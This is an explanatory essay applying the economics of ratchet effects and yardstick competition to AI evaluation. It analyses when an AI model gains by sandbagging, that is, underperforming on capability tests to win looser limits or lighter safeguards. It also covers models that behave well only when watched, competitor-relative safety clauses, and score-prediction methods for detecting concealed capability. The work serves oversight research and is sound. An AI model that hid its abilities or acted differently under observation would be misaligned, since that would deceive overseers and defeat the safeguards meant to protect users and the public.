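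These results show how supervisors set targets, but not whether employees held back. The researchers distinguish ratcheting, which means raising targets after good results, from the ratchet effect. *The Tao of target setting* (2015), a summary published by IESE, the business school of one of the researchers, concludes that relative targets help supervisors avoid the ratchet effect. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

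Peer-based targets can also discourage peers from helping one another. Holzhacker, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Target Setting and Cooperation*, examined an industrial services company whose business units shared specialized equipment and staff. A manager who lent a crane to another unit would improve that unit's results and could then face a harder target. The company gave peers' results more weight when they filtered out more noise, but less weight when cooperation mattered more.

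### An experiment with rival employers

Competition can weaken the ratchet effect without providing any information about peers. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, showed this in a laboratory experiment with 159 participants in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played highly talented workers who could run it. A computer played the less talented workers. A firm could see how much its worker produced, but not how talented the worker was.

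Each round had two stages. In the first, every firm charged a low rent, and a talented worker earned 35 points by producing a lot or 22.5 by producing little. The firm then chose a low or high rent for the second stage, which was twice as long. In that stage, a talented worker could earn 70 points at the low rent but only 34 at the high one. A talented worker who hid their talent by producing little at first and then paid the low rent therefore earned 92.5 points in total, compared with 69 for one who produced a lot and then paid the high rent.

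The researchers compared three versions of the game. In one, each worker stayed with the same firm for both stages. The other two had either twice as many firms as workers or twice as many workers as firms, so both sides could sometimes change partners.

| Version | Talented workers who produced a lot in stage one | Firms that charged the high rent after seeing high output |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 37.9% | 92.5% |
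| More firms than workers | 100% | 30.0% |
| More workers than firms | 88.4% | 93.8% |

The version without competition shows the ratchet effect clearly. In an earlier game with only one stage, the same workers produced a lot 92.9 percent of the time. Most began to hide their talent only when the firm could use what it learned.

Competition removed workers' reason to hide their talent in two ways. When firms were plentiful, a worker whose firm raised the rent could go to another, and talented workers received at least one low-rent offer in 174 of 180 cases. When workers were plentiful, firms still exploited what they learned, but a worker who produced little to get a lower rent risked not being rehired, and so not benefiting from it. Firms turned first to the other worker in 37.4 percent of cases after low output, compared with 9 percent after high output.

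The experiment shows that the ratchet effect depends on how much an agent gains by hiding ability, and that changing the agent's alternatives can reduce this gain even if the overseer learns nothing more. It doesn't test yardstick competition, because firms did not use one worker's output to judge another.

### Contracts that last several years

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche reached a much stronger conclusion about comparison itself. In their model, two firms privately know their costs, which are correlated and stay the same from year to year. The regulator can make contracts for only one year at a time and will use everything it learns, yet it can achieve the ideal outcome every year and leave the firms no information rent.

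The regulator does this by testing any firm that claims to have high costs. Suppose each firm's unit cost is either 6 or 10, each supplies one unit a year for three years, and there is an 80 percent chance that the two firms have the same cost. A low-cost firm that passed for a high-cost one would gain 4 a year, or 12 in total. In the first year, the regulator therefore pays any firm that reports a cost of 10 as follows:

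- If the other firm also reports 10, the regulator covers the cost of 10 and adds a bonus of 4.
- If the other firm reports 6, the regulator covers the cost of 10 but deducts a penalty of 16.

A firm whose cost really is 10 expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0, so it breaks even on average. A low-cost firm that lies is much more likely to face another low-cost firm, so it expects 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 16 = −12, which cancels everything it would gain by lying. Both firms therefore tell the truth, and in later years the regulator just covers their costs.

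The regulator still ratchets, since it uses the first year's reports against the firms, but the penalty is large enough to make hiding pointless. This result is stronger than Meyer and Vickers's because costs in the model are permanent, with no temporary shocks to distort the comparison, and because the regulator can set bonuses and penalties of any size.

Those sums can become very large. For a firm whose annual cost is 10, the bonus must rise to 24 and the penalty to 36 if the chance that the two firms have the same cost falls from 80 to 60 percent. The penalty also increases with more years of regulation, because the firm has more to gain by lying. Any correlation is enough in theory, but a weak one would require penalties that a firm could not pay or a court would not allow.

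Longer contracts help with this problem. In the original example, an unlucky high-cost firm would receive −6 in the first year, because the regulator would owe it 10 for its costs and deduct 16. That contract is impossible if the law forbids the regulator to demand money from firms. A three-year contract can split the same penalty into three parts of 5.33, so the firm receives 4.67 each year and still loses money, but never has to pay the regulator.

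A sequence of one-year contracts could not spread the penalty in this way. The unlucky firm would leave after the first year, and the regulator would stop paying bonuses once it knew the firms' costs. A long contract prevents both by forbidding the firm to leave and fixing the payments in advance.

The two sides might still agree to change the contract later, which often undermines long-term promises. That does no harm here because the firms already produce the right amount, so no change could make both sides better off. If the other firm reported low costs, the unlucky firm would like to escape its remaining penalties, but the regulator has no reason to agree. If both firms reported high costs, the regulator would like to stop paying bonuses, but the firms would refuse. The regulator therefore needs only a contract that neither side can break alone, which is easier to arrange than a promise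 never to renegotiate.

A long contract can use a peer that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a monopolist claims to have high costs, and a similar firm may enter the market later. The regulator can charge the monopolist a fee now and return it with a premium if an entrant arrives and also has high costs. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that the fee and premium can be set so that, on average, an honest high-cost firm breaks even on them and a low-cost firm that lies loses money. One-year contracts can't achieve this because they wouldn't oblige the regulator to return the fee.

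Faure-Grimaud and Reiche suggest that their model may explain why regulators often reimburse costs and rarely use yardsticks, because in the model one comparison at the start is enough. A simpler explanation is that suitable peers are hard to find and large penalties are hard to impose. The model also assumes that firms care only about their average profit and not about risk. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche defend this assumption for large companies with diversified shareholders, but it would not suit a small firm that a single penalty could bankrupt.

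The scheme also depends on each firm reporting independently. In the three-year example, two low-cost firms that agreed to report high costs would each gain 12 from the inflated payments and collect the bonus of 4 as well.

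## Would a model still gain by hiding if its safeguards depended on other models?

A firm can report a cost above or below its real one. An AI model in an evaluation can imitate a less capable model by failing tests it could pass, but it cannot imitate a more capable one by passing tests that are beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues base their theory on this one-sided imitation.

A model can pass as a weaker one. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to imitate weaker models on tests of hacking, science and mathematics. Its failures looked natural because it had learned from weaker models' real mistakes. Whether a model gains from this depends on how the overseer uses the score.

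### When does a low score pay?

The sandbagging example of Bergemann and colleagues concerns a model that acts for people whose aims it only partly shares. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. On any given day, the right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. The agent knows the right amount and the overseer does not. Three other quantities matter:

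- The agent's capability, *c*, is the most it is able to spend.
- Its bias, *b*(*c*), is how much more than the right amount it would choose to spend. The bias may depend on capability.
- The cap is the most that the overseer allows it to spend.

The agent spends whichever of these is smallest:

spending = min{θ + *b*(*c*), *c*, cap}.

Purchasing is only an example, and the cap in the paper can stand for a limit on spending, tool use or what the model may authorize. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and the right amount, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

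If the overseer knew *c*, it could choose the best cap for each agent. Raising the cap helps on days when the right amount is above it, because the agent would otherwise spend too little. It does harm on days when the right amount is just below the cap, because the agent then overspends by more. The first range has a length of 1 − cap and the second a length of *b*(*c*), and the two effects balance when these lengths are equal. The best cap is therefore 1 − *b*(*c*), unless the agent can't spend that much anyway:

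best cap = min{*c*, 1 − *b*(*c*)}.

An agent with a bias of 0.3 should have a cap of 0.7, or $700.

In practice, the overseer learns *c* from an evaluation, and an agent of capability *c* can produce any score up to *c*. A looser cap never hurts the agent, so it will choose the score that gives it the loosest cap. The results will therefore be truthful only if the cap never falls as measured capability rises. If a score of 0.8 led to a cap of 0.78 and a score of 1 led to a cap of 0.7, no agent would choose to score 1.

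Proposition 3 of the paper follows from this rule. Evaluation serves the overseer as well as full knowledge of every agent would if, and only if, min{*c*, 1 − *b*(*c*)} never falls as *c* rises. The result depends on how bias changes with capability:

- **Bias falls with capability.** The best cap never falls, so evaluation loses nothing. A weak and heavily biased agent would like the strong agent's cap, but it can't pass the tests.
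- **Bias rises with capability.** If the strongest agents need a tighter cap than somewhat weaker ones, evaluation does no better than one common cap.

Bias can also be greatest at middling capability. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which it rises from 0.08 to 0.48 and falls back to 0.08 as capability increases. The overseer then holds a range of middling agents to the same cap but loosens it for the most capable ones, because their scores can prove that they are past the range where bias is highest.

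### Which models would imitate a weaker one?

To model bias that rises with capability, the paper uses *b*(*c*) = 0.4*c* − 0.1. The best cap for an agent of known capability is then min{*c*, 1.1 − 0.4*c*}. This cap rises until *c* reaches about 0.786 and then falls, so every agent above 0.786 would gain by scoring 0.786, and the strongest would gain most. An agent with a capability of 1 would raise its cap from 0.7 to 0.786, while one with a capability of 0.8 would gain less than 0.01.

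The best common cap depends on how many agents have each level of capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the paper's formula gives a cap of about 0.75.

| Capability | Bias | Most it may spend if capability is known | Most it may spend under the common cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
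| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The common cap is too tight for the agent at 0.8 and too loose for the agent at 1, but neither error is serious here. For the strongest agent, the average loss is 0.054 with its own best cap, 0.055 with the common cap and 0.072 with no cap. A sensible uniform rule can therefore do almost as well as a perfect test when restrictions come in small steps and errors are mild.

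### Adding evidence that the model cannot change

Yardstick competition may offer a way around the common cap. This is an inference from the model of Bergemann and colleagues, not one of their results.

The cap must never fall as the score rises, because the score is the overseer's only evidence of capability. An outside estimate that the agent can't influence, based on comparable models or on training compute, would give the overseer more evidence. Even if the estimate shows only whether an agent's capability is above or below 0.9, the overseer can set a separate cap for each group. In the example, the best caps are about 0.77 for the lower group and 0.72 for the upper one. An agent with a capability of 1 could still score 0.78, but it would stay in the upper group and keep the cap of 0.72.

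The rule about truthful results still applies within each group, so a higher-scoring agent can have a lower cap than a lower-scoring one only if the two are in different groups. With a finer estimate, the overseer could divide the agents into more groups and bring each cap closer to the ideal, and a perfect estimate would make the evaluation unnecessary.

Bergemann and colleagues note that elicitation techniques such as adding a little noise to a model's internal values might deter some kinds of sandbagging by limiting which weaker models it can imitate. An outside estimate would instead limit how much the model gains from imitating them.

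### The price of a mistaken estimate

In practice, estimates are imperfect, and many restrictions are closer to all-or-nothing than a spending cap is. Suppose that 100 models score low on a test, of which 80 are weak and 20 are strong but hiding their ability. Restricting a weak model causes a loss of 1 in usefulness, leaving a strong model unrestricted causes a loss of 10 in expected harm, and correct decisions cause no loss.

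If the overseer believes the scores and restricts no models, the loss is 200. If it distrusts the scores and restricts every model, the loss is 80. In a third case, an outside estimate classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly, and the overseer restricts only the models that the estimate classifies as strong.

| | Estimated weak, so left free | Estimated strong, so restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Really weak | 72 models, cost 0 | 8 models, cost 8 |
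| Really strong | 2 models, cost 20 | 18 models, cost 0 |

The total cost falls to 28. The estimate is still worth using if it is right more than about 71 percent of the time.

That conclusion depends heavily on how large the loss is from leaving a strong model unrestricted. If that loss is 100 instead of 10, restricting every model still leads to a total loss of 80, but following the estimate leads to a total loss of 208. The estimate would have to be right more than 96 percent of the time to be worth using. For the most dangerous abilities, an outside estimate is therefore a better reason to restrict a model than to exempt one.

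The table also shows which models would still gain by hiding. Suppose the overseer restricts any model with either a high score or a high yardstick estimate. The 18 strong models that the estimate identifies face restrictions whatever they score, so they gain nothing by failing the test. The two strong models it misses avoid restrictions only by scoring low, so they still gain by hiding.

### A legal presumption based on compute

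The European Union's AI Act already classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, which a model can't change during a test. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when there is no finished model to test.

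The provider can contest the presumption. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notice, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments aren't well enough substantiated, the classification stands. Orrick confirms that the burden of proof lies with the provider.

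This procedure could bring back the incentive to score low, because poor test results are an obvious way to argue that a model is less capable than its compute suggests. The danger is limited because the provider bears the burden of proof. In the terms used here, the law starts with an own-score weight of zero, and the provider must argue for a higher one.

Compute is a rough measure of capability, and a developer can control it even though a model can't. A company might stop training just below the threshold, or use better methods to get the same ability from less compute. The Commission can respond by designating a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria. The provider must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Technology's Legal Edge's *European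 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a similar precaution for the broader category of general-purpose models. When a developer makes a smaller version of a large model, the compute used for the original counts too.

The presumption isn't full yardstick competition. Shleifer's regulator updates a firm's price whenever other firms' costs change, but the legal threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup> until the Commission changes it, whatever comparable models turn out to be capable of.

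### Safeguards borrowed from other models

Developers can compare their own models more closely because they have tested them all. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used before, called AI Safety Level 3. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic judged from the pace of progress that later models would soon be near the threshold, so it decided in advance to apply the protections to its next top model.

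Opus 4's own scores could not have influenced that decision, because Anthropic based it on evidence from earlier models. The tests then supported the decision. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. But the company kept the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them, so later scores could still affect whether the protections stayed.

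Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and stayed under the earlier, weaker protections. Anthropic based this decision on the model's own results, even though it had placed a more capable model under stricter rules. There is no sign that Sonnet 4 hid anything, but a model that did could have gained by it. Anthropic's one partial defense was that it compiled scores from several versions saved during training, including versions without safety training. A model would have had to hide its ability in every relevant version.

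The protections had the kind of drawbacks that the table above lists for a weak model under restriction. Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate requests and to require a moderate amount of extra computing power. It planned exemptions for vetted organizations with a legitimate need for the blocked material.

By June 2026, comparison with other models had become a routine part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses it in three ways:

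- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic had already treated a predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, as able to help people with basic training, as a precaution. Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable, so it received similar protections. On one virology task it scored 0.79, just below the level of 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, while the older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic did not take the drop as evidence of a real loss of ability.
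- **Cyberattacks.** Sonnet 5 received safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are more capable than it is.
- **Automated AI research.** Anthropic had concluded that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test, for example 76.1 percent against 85.3 percent on a compiler-writing task. Anthropic therefore applied the same conclusion to Sonnet 5.

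The treatment of biological and chemical weapons comes closest to a yardstick. Once a weaker predecessor has protections, a successor can't easily lose them by scoring slightly lower. The reasoning about AI research protects much less against concealment, because it uses Sonnet 5's own scores to show that Sonnet 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, and a model that hid its ability would also appear weaker. The argument would be stronger if it used evidence the model can't influence, such as its size or training compute.

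Low scores can also reduce scrutiny. Because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests for biological and chemical risks, without expert testers or trials with human participants. Anthropic's policy also requires a new published risk analysis only when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analyzed. Both practices are sensible ways to save effort if scores reflect a model's real capability, but they give a model trying to avoid scrutiny a reason to score just below the leading model. To check for this, Anthropic reviewed transcripts from some of the dangerous-capability tests and generally found no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

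Anthropic has also used comparison to avoid a judgment it found hard to make. In February 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult and subjective to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Someone must still measure whether the new model exceeds the old one.

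### Would a model respond to the rule?

A yardstick can stop models from hiding only if their behavior responds to the consequences of their scores. In the purchasing example, the agent gains from a looser cap by definition, since the cap keeps it from spending as much as it would choose. Many actual safeguards affect the model less directly. Better security against the theft of a model's files, for example, might not obstruct anything the model tends to do. A rule that changes the model itself seems more likely to provoke concealment. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers precede ordinary data-analysis tasks with a note that presents them as a dangerous-capability evaluation and warns that any version scoring above a ceiling will have its capability for sabotage removed.

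Researchers could use such a setup to test the yardstick argument directly, by changing the note so that removal depended on the scores of comparable models and checking whether the model then performed better. If it kept underperforming, the yardstick would have failed as an incentive.

The model must also anticipate the rule in some sense. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One is strategic awareness, in which a model recognizes an evaluation and works out how its score will affect its later treatment. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which a rational agent's best strategy includes sandbagging. The other is selection, which requires no understanding. Developers retrain or withdraw models whose misconduct they detect, but undetected misconduct survives. Over many rounds, this can favor models that behave well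 only when observed.

A yardstick would affect these two routes differently. A strategically aware model would stop hiding its ability only if it believed that its own score no longer mattered much. A model that had learned from older documents that high scores bring restrictions might keep hiding its ability after the rule had changed. If selection had produced the concealment, announcing a new rule would do nothing. Developers would have to apply the rule over several rounds of training, so that versions that hid ability no longer fared better than versions that didn't.

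Models often recognize tests. In Anthropic's automated audits of Sonnet 5's behavior, the model showed clear awareness that it might be in an evaluation in about 6 percent of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. The clearest hint of sandbagging that Anthropic found came from a version without safety training, which considered giving a superficial answer to a biology task it took to be a test, then decided against it. To gain by hiding, a model would need to recognize the test and also know how the overseer weighs its score against other evidence.

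The losses also fall on different parties. An inefficient water company under Shleifer's rule loses its own money. When an overseer restricts an AI model, the developer pays for the safeguards and loses sales, and users lose access or have legitimate requests blocked. The developer therefore has the clearest motive to resist a high outside estimate, either by contesting it or by arguing that the model should be compared with weaker ones. A yardstick could reduce a developer's reason to train a model to fail capability tests, even if it never influenced the model's own behavior.

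A mistaken estimate can also be unfair, as in the example of the water company in the hills, because the developer of a model that really is weaker than its peers will face restrictions it did nothing to deserve. Letting the developer present evidence is fair, but the more weight that evidence gets, the more a model or a developer can gain from low scores.

### Policies tied to competitors' conduct

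Some AI companies already consider other companies' models when setting their own safeguards, but with the opposite result, as a competitor's model can justify weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 published safety frameworks and found that at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The companies reasoned that strict safeguards on one model do little good if people can get the same dangerous help from another.

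Under a yardstick based on ability, a capable competitor is a reason for more caution because it suggests that one's own model may be capable too. Under these clauses, a competitor that is both capable and poorly protected is a reason for less caution. Overestimating a competitor's ability would therefore lead to needless restrictions under the yardstick, but to unjustified relaxation of safeguards under the clauses. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities, and may not know what protections a competitor has.

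Shleifer's scheme suggests why this is dangerous, since every firm that cuts its costs puts pressure on the others. Safeguards are a cost, so if the required level depends on what rivals spend on safety, the same pressure can drive that spending down. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could set the standard for the whole industry. Standards could also erode gradually if each company accepts a small increase in risk that looks harmless alone. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 2 percent, the combined increase is about 22 percent.

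The companies' reasoning also fails for some kinds of risk. It works best for deliberate misuse, but even then only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by combining it with another. It works badly for accidents, which become more common as more people use poorly protected models. It may work worst for loss of control. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk.

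Meta went further by building the comparison into its framework's threshold. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that would not otherwise occur. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that its own did not meet this test.

OpenAI's clause offers some protection against a race to the bottom. Before relaxing its own safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. However, the last condition lets OpenAI's minimum level of protection fall whenever the competitor weakens its safeguards. OpenAI's revision of the framework may change this clause.

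Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

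An overseer could avoid this problem by deciding in advance which safeguards each level of ability requires, and using other models only to help estimate a model's ability. The overseer could then tighten a model's safeguards if a competitor's model got strong results, but could not loosen them because a competitor was careless.

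## How is a model's expected score estimated from other models and from compute?

To use other models in this way, an overseer needs a prediction precise enough to compare with a test result. Researchers developed the main prediction methods to track AI progress and reduce the cost of testing. Using these predictions as expected scores in a search for concealed capability is an inference from that work, but it requires little new mathematics.

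### A shared scale of ability

Suppose one model took an easy math test and another took a hard one. Their scores can't be compared directly, but the results of any models that took both tests show how much harder the second test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses such overlaps to place models and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on a single scale. This method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI updates as new results come in.

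The method gives each model an ability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The expected score flattens near 0 percent when ability is far below the difficulty, and near 100 percent when it is far above. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

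Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after leaving out models with three or fewer results. Their program starts every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores alone can't determine the scale, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the slope to 1 and the difficulty to 0 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

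On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's index rescales abilities so that these two models score 130 and 150, so one unit of ability equals about 24 index points. On both scales, only the differences between models are meaningful.

The curves explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the curves fit scores the method had already used, so an unseen score would probably be harder to predict.

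The main simplification is that a single number represents each model's general ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than this number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the developers had different priorities.

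### From ability to an expected score

An overseer that suspects that a score is too low should estimate the model's ability without it, because including it lowers the expected score and hides part of the shortfall. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value. If a model has four equally weighted results and underperforms on one, its estimated ability falls by about a quarter of the shortfall on that benchmark.

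Suppose a model's ability, estimated from its other results, is 1.0 above the difficulty of a test with a slope of 1. The estimate has a standard error, or typical error, of 0.3. The expected score is σ(1.0), or 73 percent. Moving the estimate one standard error in either direction gives a range of σ(0.7) to σ(1.3), or 67 to 79 percent.

The model scores 55 percent. Running the curve backwards gives

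ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.2,

so the score implies an ability only 0.2 above the test's difficulty. That is 0.8 lower than expected, or 2.7 standard errors. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a difference of 0.8 is almost the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months apart.

The test also adds noise. If it has only 100 questions, luck gives the score a standard error of about 5 percentage points, equivalent to 0.2 in ability. The two errors combine to √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, which reduces the gap to 2.2 standard errors. With 1,000 questions, luck would add very little to the combined error.

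The same loss of ability can also have almost no effect on the score if the test is too easy or too hard. The table shows how scores change on three tests with a slope of 1 when a model performs as if its ability were 0.8 lower.

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Score with ability 0.8 lower | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 18 points |
| −3 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

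An overseer should therefore choose tests on which it expects a score near the middle of the range. Epoch AI takes a similar precaution with its indexes for particular fields, such as mathematics, which include a model only if it scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks.

The overseer must also know the highest possible score. ExploitGym, for example, asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its makers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65 percent as a perfect score. An overseer who expected 100 percent would see a 35-point shortfall in a model that had succeeded on every flaw where success was possible.

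### Filling in a table of scores

A single ability score can't represent a model that is strong at coding and weak at mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, allow for such differences with a method also used to predict how viewers will rate films they haven't seen. Their table has a row for each of 84 models and a column for each of 133 benchmarks. Public sources supplied 2,604 scores, which fill 23 percent of the cells, and their program, BenchPress, predicts the rest.

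They found that the table effectively has rank 2, meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark capture most of the pattern. Using more numbers than that made predictions of hidden scores worse. In smaller tables with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90 percent of the variation among models. One factor tracks general ability, with the strongest recent models at the top and small or old ones at the bottom. The other separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents toward one end and competition mathematics and web research toward the other.

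BenchPress makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score *s* to *x* = ln(*s* ÷ (100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. It rescales each benchmark so that the average converted score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
3. It predicts each missing value as *x̂* = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>. An offset is how far the average for that model or benchmark lies from the overall average. The *u*s belong to the model and the *v*s to the benchmark.
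4. It reverses the first two steps to get a percentage.

The program chooses the *u*s and *v*s to minimize

sum of (*x* − *x̂*)² over known scores + 0.1 × (sum of all *u*² and *v*²).

The second term keeps it from fitting noise.

For example, suppose a model's average is 0.5 above the overall average, its *u*s are 0.6 and −0.4, and a benchmark's *v*s are 0.5 and 0.3. Step 2 has already set the overall average and the benchmark offset to zero, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.68 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If the converted scores on that benchmark average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted converted score is 0.88, which corresponds to 71 percent. The model's offset alone would have given 67 percent.

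To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, but a few errors were very large.

A harder test simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, the researchers revealed a few of its scores and predicted the rest from those scores and data on earlier models only. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are automatically zero.

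A language model can make similar predictions. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. Some published results may have been in its training data, an advantage it would not have with an unreleased model.

A score slightly below the expected one is weak evidence of concealed capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more than 5 points. An overseer would need to test the suspect model and its peers in the same way before taking a gap of that size seriously.

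### What makes a score hard to predict?

Prediction errors also differ by a factor of about 40 from model to model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for good or bad predictions and found clear evidence for eight.

Scores on a benchmark are harder to predict when they vary widely, when few models have been tested on it, or when no other benchmark closely tracks it. A model's scores are harder to predict when few of them are known, when no other model has a very similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, or when the table contains only much older models. Predictions are also less accurate for weaker models and for models that do not reason at length before answering.

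Removing every other benchmark on the same subject did not clearly worsen predictions of a model's score, and neither did removing every other model from the same developer. An overseer might therefore be able to predict a dangerous-capability score from ordinary tests of coding or science, which a model has less reason to fail deliberately. The overseer could also compare a developer's models with those of its rivals, rather than depend on one company's models.

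Expected scores are harder to estimate for dangerous-capability tests, because many of these tests are private or new and few models have public scores on them. To build an index of cyber ability, Epoch AI had to gather results on about 15 benchmarks from company reports, leaderboards and charts published by the UK AI Security Institute. An overseer with the legal power to demand results could fill in more of the missing scores.

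BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each of its predictions is, based on the amount of supporting data and how much several prediction methods disagree. Among the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. An overseer could look for shortfalls mainly on tests where the expected score is this reliable.

### Predicting scores from training compute

Both methods so far rely on the tested model's results on other tests. If the model scores low on all of them, its expected score falls too. An estimate based on training compute avoids this problem because a model can't change its training compute during a test.

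Researchers have long known that larger training runs produce more capable models at a fairly regular rate within a model family, a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. Comparing families is harder because some get more ability from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by splitting the prediction in two:

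capability = *a* × ln(compute) + *b*,

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = weighted sum of capabilities + constant.

Each family has its own *a* and *b*, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The link from capabilities to scores is the same for all families. The researchers estimate compute as 6 × parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) × training tokens (pieces of text). For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

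Ruan and colleagues examined the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores, and the first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within each family, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The researchers then fitted their equations to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Predictions from measured capabilities were accurate even on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. This is awkward for an overseer, because the researchers measured capabilities from each model's own benchmark scores, which a model could influence, unlike its compute.

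Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to improve the method. His "structured capabilities model" lets a model's size influence several underlying capabilities, which in turn influence scores. It also gives every test its own error term, so that a badly worded test does not distort the capability estimates:

converted scores = loadings × (*w* × ln(size) + residual) + test error.

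The loadings measure how much each test depends on each capability, and *w* measures how strongly size affects the capability. The residual is the part of a model's capability that its size does not explain.

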